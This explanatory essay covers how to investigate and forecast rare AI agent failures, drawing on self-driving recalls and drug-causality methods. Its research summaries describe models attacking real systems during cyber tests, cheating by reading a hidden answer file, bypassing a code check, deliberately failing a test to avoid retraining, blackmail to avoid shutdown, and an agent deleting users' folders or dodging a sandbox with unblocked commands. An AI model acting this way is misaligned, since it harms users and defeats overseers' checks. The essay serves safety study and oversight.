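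The failure had happened only once, so counting incidents could not have shown that it was systematic. The evidence came from the car's records, which showed that the software had misclassified the collision and then followed a standing rule to pull over. Every car in the fleet had the same software and rule. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023 and estimated that, without the update, a similar event could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so by that estimate the chance of at least one such event by then was 5–39%.

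Counting minor collisions would not have revealed the problem, because pulling over after one is normally the right thing to do and earlier cases would have looked like successes. The useful warning sign would have been a collision that the software misclassified but in which nobody was trapped, and only Cruise could have looked for those.

Nobody found out whether the update worked on the road. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise would have needed about 30 million driverless miles without a recurrence to show that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million miles.

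### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also began investigating Waymo after a media report of a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car had driven around a school bus that was stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 more incidents, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

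The cars' behaviour pointed to a common cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then set off again before its signals had ended, whereas a car that never noticed the bus would have driven straight past. The trigger was therefore narrow enough to describe and test. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

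The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's complaint that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring it about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the final update, because some may have happened before 17 November. Later cases are stronger evidence. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

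One of those later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. A video of the street would show the same violation as in the autumn, a car stopping and then passing the bus, but this time a person had made the mistake. A change to the driving software might not have prevented it, though Waymo could have programmed the car to stay put whenever its own cameras disagreed with the answer.

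Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, so Waymo's cars may be better than people at stopping for school buses. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate, though, because nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars encounter. Even a low rate would not rule out a systematic flaw.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the period after it may have been longer, with more cars on the road and more people watching them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging but weak evidence,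 because schools close for the summer and many violations never lead to a citation. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which had documented 19 violations.

The reports on these cases do not mention any injured children, but the violations matter as precursors because a car that passes a stopped bus could hit a child crossing the road. The first widely reported collision between a Waymo car and a child near a school was in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car hit them, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's summary of the crash does not mention a school bus. Fixing the bus problem removes only one way for a car to hit a child, so a fall in bus violations is weak evidence that the risk of other kinds of collision has fallen.

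### Precursors for AI agents

AI agents produce many possible precursors, such as when a sandbox blocks a command, a user refuses permission or interrupts a session, or someone restores a folder from the bin. The best precursors are failures that did no damage only because of luck or a safeguard. For example, if GPT-5.6 had tried to redefine $HOME inside a sandbox, it would have harmed nobody, but the attempt would have been evidence of the same flaw. Codex's habit of deleting and re-creating a file is also a good precursor, because it does harm only when something interrupts the agent halfway.

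The invented company can count how often its sandbox blocked the agent from deleting files outside the user's project. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that users gave the agent unrestricted access in 20% of sessions with the old version and 60% with the new one, and that the sandbox was active in the rest.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 8 million | 2 million |
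| Blocked deletions | 400 | 300 |
| Blocked deletions per million sessions | 50 | 150 |
| Blocked deletions involving linked folders | 40 | 10 |
| The same, per million sessions | 5 | 5 |
| Sessions with the sandbox active | 6.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Linked-folder blocks per million sandboxed sessions | 6.3 | 12.5 |

The total tripled, as did the number of lost folders per session, but this match doesn't confirm much because most of the blocked deletions were attempts to clear harmless temporary files. If all three real losses involved linked folders, only the blocks involving linked folders share their cause. Those blocks should be counted per sandboxed session, because a sandbox can only block a deletion in a session where it is active. Their rate doubled by that measure, though it did not rise across all sessions. With only ten such blocks in the new version, the doubling could still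 be luck, since chance would produce at least that many about 5% of the time.

Changes to the safeguard can be as misleading as changes in how people use the agent. If the company updates its sandbox to block more kinds of dangerous command, the number of blocks will rise even though users are safer. A blocked agent may also retry the same command 12 times, which should count as one session rather than 12 near misses. Or it may try a different command that the sandbox doesn't block, and the log will show a successful block shortly before the user loses the folder. The company should apply the same blocking rules to the recorded commands of both versions, and read what the agent did after each block.

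Training against a precursor can make it useless as a warning sign. If the company penalises the model whenever the sandbox blocks it, the model may learn to leave linked folders alone, or it may learn to delete them with commands that the sandbox allows. The number of blocks would fall in both cases. To find out which the model had learned, engineers would have to search for deletions that the sandbox did not block, including in sessions with unrestricted access.

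The blocked attempts are useful for finding the cause even when the counts are too ambiguous to show whether the new version is worse. The company has only three sessions in which the new version destroyed a user's files, but it has another ten in which it tried to delete something through a linked folder and failed. Engineers can examine and rerun all 13.

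## Finding the cause by replaying the incident

Doctors often have to judge single cases, as the company's engineers must with these 13 sessions. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, someone has to decide whether the drug caused the illness. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) lists the most widely used methods as a system from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre and the Naranjo scale. To use the Naranjo scale, doctors answer ten questions and add up the scores, counting "Don't know" as 0.

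| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established that the drug does this? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the illness begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it come back when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it come back with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
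| Did blood tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the illness? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more classes the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one and 1 to 4 as a possible one. The patients in *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* each scored 2. Their eye inflammation began after vaccination (+2) and objective evidence confirmed it (+1), but it had other possible causes (−1). A rating of "possible" is weak evidence that the drug was the cause, since almost any illness that follows a drug will receive it.

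Doctors call stopping the drug a dechallenge and giving it again a rechallenge. *A pharmacovigilance study on patients of bronchial asthma in a teaching hospital* uses "definite" only for reactions that improve when the patient stops the drug and reappear on re-exposure. But giving a drug again is rarely ethical when it nearly killed the patient, and doctors often lack other information too. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

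Even a successful rechallenge can be ambiguous. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed after moving to a higher dose, improved off the drug and relapsed on returning to that dose. The case scored 7. But the amount of semaglutide in the body takes about a week to halve, so roughly a quarter remained after the two-week break. The second trial therefore started from a different state than the first, so the case report treats the relapse only as supporting evidence.

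Some single cases are convincing without a rechallenge. If a patient takes the HIV drug indinavir and passes a kidney stone made of indinavir, the drug's role is beyond doubt. Similarly, a log of the coding agent running the delete command proves that the agent deleted the files, though not that it would do so again.

Without proof of this kind, experts can be badly wrong about single cases. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) describes a large trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators judged five deaths to be related to the treatment, without knowing which patients had received the drug. Three of those five patients had received a placebo, so at least three judgements were wrong. The investigators could not see what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Engineers who blame the model after reading a deletion log have the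 same problem, but they can replay the incident to test their explanation.

### Rechallenging a model

A developer can replay an incident hundreds of times in a sandbox without harming anyone, and can start every run from the same state if that state was recorded. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious behaviour by AI models, lists the full transcript and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum record. The invented company should also keep the exact model version, its standing instructions, the permission settings and the versions of the tools. The snapshot must be from before the deletion, or the agent will start in a folder that is already empty.

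The engineers should first replay one of the three harmful sessions without changing anything. Suppose they run it 200 times from the user's first request, and the agent deletes the linked folder in 30 of the replays. That session's failure rate is then about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11–21%. If every session carried the same risk of 1.5 in a million, the chance of even one deletion in 200 replays would be 0.03%. So the engineers have good evidence that something about this session triggers the failure, although they don't yet know what.

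The result depends heavily on where the replay starts. If the engineers start just after the agent has written the deletion command, nearly every replay will end in a deletion, even if the agent wrote it by a rare fluke. These replays would show only that the agent runs commands it has written.

A guessing-game experiment shows that a run's course can be set early. Researchers asked models from the Chinese company Moonshot to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and left the number in a file the models could open. Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the file in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers then had it continue from the opening passage of its reasoning in one of those six runs. The passage did not mention cheating, but the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. Anyone who replayed the run only from after that passage would have concluded that Kimi K2.5 usually cheats.

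Later starting points are still useful for finding where a session went wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a binary search. The engineers replay the session from its middle to see whether the failure is already likely at that point. If it is, they search the earlier half in the same way; otherwise, they search the later half. In a session of 400 steps, nine rounds would be enough to find the turning point, if there is only one.

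In 2026, Anthropic used replay to investigate incidents in which its Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. Replays showed that this was not a reliable safeguard. When Anthropic replayed the session from that moment, for up to ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

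The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, so that a model that continued once would keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Changing one element at a time

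Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes this text a good source of hypotheses. The engineers should read it in many replays, including those where the failure doesn't occur. Suppose the agent often describes the linked folder as a temporary copy in the replays where it deletes data. The engineers can test whether the link matters by counterfactual replay, which means changing one element and seeing whether the failure rate changes. The results below are invented.

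| Change to the session | Deletions in 200 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| An ordinary temporary folder replaces the link | 0 |
| The old version of the model replaces the new one | 15 |
| An earlier version of the file tool replaces the current one | 28 |

The link appears to be necessary. None of the 200 replays without it failed, although by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The model version matters too. The old version had the same flaw but failed about half as often, 15 times compared with 30, and chance would produce a gap that wide only 2–3% of the time. There is no sign that the tool matters, but 200 replays of each kind could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

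Replacing the link with an ordinary folder may also have changed the folder's name, its size or the number of files the agent saw. The engineers should therefore try a second change without these side effects, such as keeping the link but adding a note that says where it leads. If both changes reduce the deletions, the explanation is much better supported.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of investigation. The system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then tests possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and sampling another 30 responses for each. One investigation attributed a coding error by Google's model Gemma to misleading parameter names, which anyone can test by renaming the parameters.

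Thirty replays are enough to notice a failure that occurs 15% of the time, because the chance that none of them shows it is less than 1%. They are too few to compare moderate failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 5%, engineers need about 140 replays each before and after the change. They should also repeat promising edits with fresh replays before trusting the results. If they test 15 edits that have no effect, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

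### Several causes at once

In another experiment, researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to make an email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. The researchers then changed the documents and instructions.

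| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless material replaces the surveillance | 0% |
| Removal of the ethically troubling content | 35% |
| A statement that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Removal of a sentence about working without supervision | 51% |
| Removal of several factors together | about 3% |

The drop to 0% shows that the surveillance material triggers the disclosure, but not which aspect of the material matters. Ethical content has the largest effect of any single factor, but the model still disclosed the surveillance in 35% of runs without that content. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several factors at once.

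Testing factors one at a time would have missed the effect of the client's country, because stronger reasons for disclosure hid it. When the researchers changed only the country, from Myanmar to Sweden, the disclosure rate fell from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After they had removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The Naranjo scale has the same limitation. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that the scale assesses one drug at a time and does not consider interactions between drugs.

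A more thorough approach is to vary many features of the situation at once. In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK's AI Security Institute randomly switched 12 features on and off in 11 test environments with 23 models. The 12 features have 4,096 possible combinations. Because they are switched at random, every run provides evidence about all of them, and analysts can also look for pairs of features that matter only together. The study took more than 600,000 runs.

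UK AISI found that a conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators raised the rate of unsanctioned actions by a factor of about 1.5. Plain instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of also had a large effect. UK AISI says it has less evidence about why these features matter. A conflict might give the model a reason to delete a message, or might just draw the model's attention to the delete button.

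A coding company rarely needs a study of this size. It can test the few factors its engineers suspect, one at a time and in pairs. It should then predict what will happen in new cases, because a cause found by editing three sessions may apply only to those three. The engineers could build 50 new projects with linked folders, in different programming languages and on different operating systems. If linked folders are the trigger, the agent should sometimes delete data in these projects and almost never in copies that have ordinary folders. This test would not measure how often customers have such projects.

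### Mistakes and misalignment

So far the engineers know when the agent deletes data, but not whether it has misunderstood the task or is knowingly ignoring the user. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses "mistake" for harm that an AI system causes without realising it, and "misalignment" for cases in which the system knowingly violates the user's intent. The distinction affects the remedy. A filter that holds every delete command until the user approves should be enough if the agent is confused about where a link leads, but an agent that is knowingly overriding the user may look for a command that the filter doesn't recognise.

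Words such as "knew" suggest a human mind, and a model may not have stable beliefs or motives. The essay treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, which is a modest but testable definition.

The same research group developed its methods in *Model Incrimination* (2026), using six environments in which models behaved in worrying ways. The researchers formed hypotheses by reading the models' written reasoning, then tested those hypotheses by changing the environments. They had no known true cause to check their answers against, so they looked for agreement between independent experiments.

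In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had a simple programming task that included adding an automatic check to a software library. The check blocked the model from saving its work until it had fixed many old errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, although its instructions prohibited this. In its reasoning, the model often said that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

The researchers tested whether the model took shortcuts because it was disposed to avoid effort or because it misunderstood the job. If it was avoiding effort, it should take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it had misunderstood the job, some of its answers to third-person questions about the situation should have allowed the errors to stay, but none did. Both results point to a disposition to avoid effort.

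They then looked for signs that the model knew the developer would object. They let it choose how broad a review its work would get, and only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. A model hiding something should choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly, but this never happened. The researchers concluded that the model really was avoiding effort, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were cautious about the second conclusion because the model might have misunderstood the choice, recognised it as a test, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

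Other cases turned out to be closer to mistakes. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would stop its release and trigger retraining. Its reasoning showed that it was confused about whether the user wanted it to fail, although the behavior looks like self-preservation. When researchers made the user's wishes clear, the rate dropped to 4.2%.

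Some well-known tests found that models would blackmail people who were about to shut them down. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study in which Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction from such a test. The instruction told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing it cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so the instruction accounted for most of the blackmail in that test. But a model that still blackmails someone in 18% of runs has a serious problem. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.

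The essay lists ten worrying behaviours with benign explanations. Its authors chose the examples to make that point, so the list can't show how often such explanations are right, and a few of them are debatable. In one example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help another model solve mathematics problems in general, but it often copied in the answers to the practice questions. It stopped when the researchers made it state after each step whether it risked doing this. They attribute the copying to poor judgement, but a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop when asked. A better test would also have it answer an unrelated question after each step, such as whether its prompt was clearly written. If the copying continued, the interruption alone could not explain why the original question had stopped it.

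### When the written reasoning misleads

In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models in the cybersecurity incidents had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had written this many times in their reasoning. By September, after replaying the incidents, Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

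The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed it from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding evidence that the surrounding systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. If belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less frequent. The model always abandoned its original route only when Anthropic stated explicitly that the target was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated target instead.

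Claude Opus 4.7 behaved similarly in its own incident, but for a different reason. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it.

| Addition to the Opus 4.7 session | Replays in which the model engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

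More evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, but evidence that the model lacked permission did. The replays suggest that clearer labels on real systems would have done little for Opus 4.7, which had already identified the company as real. Without the replays, a reader of the two transcripts might have recommended a fix like this for both models.

Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards has similar problems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. In the guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking called its own cheating legitimate about 80% of the time when asked just afterwards, but never when asked about the same behaviour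 in the third person. These answers show what a model can recognise in a calm setting, but not what guided it during the run. This is also a reason for caution about the third-person test in the case of the tedious programming job.

Researchers can also use tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools by having an agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with the tools predicted no better than an agent that had only read the transcript. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, so the tools may do better on elaborate deception. For an incident like a deleted folder, rerunning the session with the edited prompt takes less effort and is more reliable.

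### Tracing the cause into training

In the invented replays, the new model deleted data twice as often as the old one under identical conditions, so something in its training probably made it worse. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and the company can run the same replays on each one. If the deletion rate was about 7% until the last stage of training and 15% after it, the engineers should look for the cause in that stage.

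Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, repeated part of the training of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints. A tendency to give harmful answers had emerged during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Goodfire ranked the training pairs by how much they appeared to contribute to the behaviour. It then repeated that stage from the checkpoint before it, either without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or with their "better" and "worse" labels swapped, and compared the results with a model retrained on the original data.

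That comparison is necessary because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models by chance. The coding company would also benefit from a run that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen examples. If this reduced the deletions as much as leaving out the suspect examples did, the suspect examples would not be the cause.

Some changes are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Another Goodfire technique exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training. It works on the scores that determine each token's probability:

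amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. If training made a token three times as probable, an α of 2 multiplies its probability by roughly nine more, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Goodfire tried this on small models trained on medical advice, a fraction of it bad, which sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Amplification made those answers 10 to 300 times as common. The coding company could use it to look for other dangerous habits in the new version, but should confirm each one in the real model, since an exaggerated model may do things that the real one never would.

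Engineers can also give both versions the same prompts and ask another language model to describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods of this kind are competitive with ones that analyse the models' internal features.

Even a developer with full access may not find the cause of a flaw. Anthropic tried to trace Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence. In about 0.025% of episodes in one stage of training, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Its surroundings in training usually were simulated, which might have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the training did not obviously reward it.

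Anthropic then trained a second model from a checkpoint in the middle of that stage, with more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the average was 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the second model. The exercises seem to reduce the habit, but their absence can't have created it, because it was already strong at the checkpoint. Anthropic found no single root cause.

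### Incidents that do not reproduce

Replay fails if the engineers can't rebuild the conditions of the incident. An agent may have used a website that has since changed, or a database that other people were editing. Developers can have a language model imitate the missing service, but its replies may differ from the real ones in the detail that mattered. A replay can also easily lose the original timing. The Codex habit of deleting and re-creating files destroys data only if something interrupts the agent between the two steps, so replays would always look safe unless the engineers added interruptions on purpose.

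A model may also behave differently because it recognises that the situation is a reconstruction. Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, its reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. These runs alone don't show how often it would do the same in a situation it believed was real. In the disclosure experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. That is mildly reassuring, though a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

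Clean replays are much weaker evidence than replays that fail. Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that an incident had a trigger, but only a 50% chance that their reconstruction would include it. They run 200 replays and nothing goes wrong. If there was no trigger, this result was almost certain. If there was one, the result still had a probability of about 50%, because the reconstruction may have left the trigger out. The likelihood ratio is only 2 to 1 against a trigger, so the probability of one falls from 80% to 67%. Another 2,000 clean replays would hardly change that, because the remaining doubt is about whether the reconstruction includes the trigger. The engineers would learn more from restoring a missing detail, such as the original network connection or the user's other open programs, and running another 200 replays.

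## Estimating how often the flaw will appear in use

Replays that reproduce a deletion show that the flaw exists, but not how many users it will harm. To estimate that, the engineers multiply how often the trigger occurs in real use by how often the agent then fails:

expected failures = sessions × share with the trigger × failure rate under the trigger

In the invented replays, the agent deleted the linked folder 15% of the time. Linked folders appear in about 1% of ordinary sessions, or 20,000 of the new version's 2 million. At the replay rate, the agent would have deleted the folder in 3,000 of those sessions, but the company knows of only three deletions. Some users may not have noticed or complained, but that is very unlikely to account for the other 2,997. The link therefore can't be the whole trigger, even though the replays suggest that it is necessary.

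Suppose the engineers return to the replays and find that the agent deletes the folder only if it is cleaning up, no sandbox is active and the link has a temporary-sounding name. They search the logs and find 20 sessions that meet all these conditions. The estimate is now 20 × 15%, or three deletions (1.5 per million sessions), which matches what happened.

### The uncertainty in each factor

The 15% comes from 30 deletions in 200 replays, so its standard error is about 17% of its value. The count of 20 sessions is exact for the past, but as a prediction for the next 2 million sessions it has a standard error of about 22% (1 ÷ √20). The estimate multiplies these two independent factors, so its relative error is the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors, or 28%. The 95% interval for the expected number of deletions in those 2 million sessions is about 1.7 to 5.2. The three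 deletions alone gave an interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the replays and the log search narrowed it considerably. If people keep using the agent in the same way, the company should expect about 15 deletions over the next 10 million sessions, with an interval of 9 to 26.

That interval is too narrow if the replayed session is not typical of the 20, and it probably isn't. The engineers chose it because it ended in a deletion, which is more likely in sessions with a high failure rate. Suppose five of the 20 sessions fail half the time and the other 15 fail about 3% of the time, for an average of 15%. A session that ended in a deletion is probably one of the five, and such sessions would fail in about 42% of replays on average. Applying that rate to all 20 sessions would give a forecast of about eight deletions instead of three. The engineers should therefore replay all 20 sessions ten times each,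 including those that ended well, rather than one harmful session 200 times.

The number of triggered sessions is harder to estimate if the logs don't record every condition. If the engineers had to read sessions by hand, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none of the 20 triggered sessions about 90% of the time. From such a sample, they could only conclude by the rule of three that up to 600 of the 2 million sessions might contain the trigger, which would be enough to cause 90 deletions.

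### Why prompts from incidents overstate the rate

Developers often collect prompts that have caused failures and test each new model on them. This is a sensible way to check for old problems, but the failure rate on these prompts is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's tests with challenging prompts, such as the self-harm conversations mentioned earlier, use a collection of this kind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on these tests with rates in real ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, with both rates per 100,000 responses.

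| Type of disallowed content | On challenging prompts | In real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | 61 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 3.7 | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratios differ so much that no single correction factor could turn one column into the other. The error in the last row is in the opposite direction, because the model passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still failed in real use. The tests were also poor at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. They predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models.

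Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose sampling real traffic instead. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Since the conversations are a fair sample of use, the share of bad responses is a direct estimate of the rate after release. If a failure never appears in *N* responses, they add half a failure to the count and forecast a rate of 0.5 ÷ (*N* + 1) rather than zero.

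This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases, and its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But it was not clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which should matter most to a company that wants to know about changes, it did so in 8.

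The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in what users ask for mattered less in their data, but these changes will not always be small, and OpenAI warns about them in its report on GPT-5.5.

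Outsiders can try the same thing with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate given that the chats were with much older models, but nobody has shown that the method works for coding agents.

### Sampling an agent's sessions

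Simulating a coding agent has the same problem as replaying an incident, since the agent's files and servers may have changed. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real session over the simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator lacked these aids, it did so only 11.6% of the time.

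OpenAI reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the file-deletion reports. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI said the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though absolute rates remained low. To forecast how many folders they will lose, a customer would also need a failure rate and a number of sessions.

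Random sampling can also miss flaws as rare as the invented agent's. With about 700,000 sampled responses, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 responses. The agent deletes data once in about 670,000 sessions, so replaying 700,000 random sessions would produce about one deletion on average, with a 35% chance of producing none.

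The engineers can do much better by sampling unevenly, as Williams and colleagues suggest for very rare failures, and correcting for it afterwards. If they replay all 20,000 sessions with linked folders once each, they should see about three deletions. Linked folders appear in 1% of sessions, so the estimated overall rate is

(3 ÷ 20,000) × 1% = 1.5 per million sessions

for a hundredth of the work of replaying all 2 million. This covers only the flaw that the engineers already know about. If they also replayed 20,000 sessions without linked folders and saw no deletions, the rate among those sessions could still be as high as 150 per million.

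### Extrapolating from a small test

Before a release, a developer may have only a few hundred or thousand test queries, none of which produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict from such a test what will happen across a much larger number of queries.

Developers begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to that query shows the bad behaviour. For the replayed deletion session, it is about 15%. A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish between two queries that both got a safe answer, though their elicitation probabilities may be one in a hundred and one in a billion. Developers can estimate the probability by sampling many responses. If the bad behaviour is one specific sentence, they can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's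 tokens.

If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few queries with high probabilities often account for most of this risk. A large deployment will probably include some that are worse than any in the test, so Jones and colleagues need to predict how bad the worst ones will be. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score that rises with it:

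ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the top scores of many distributions follow a simple pattern. If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, then the logarithm of *S* falls in a straight line as ψ rises:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, which they convert back into a probability:

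ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln *p* by the same proportion. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third twice more, *p* reaches 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A model that looked fairly safe in a test of 1,000 queries would therefore fail about one time in eight on the worst query in 100,000, and a large deployment should contain such a query.

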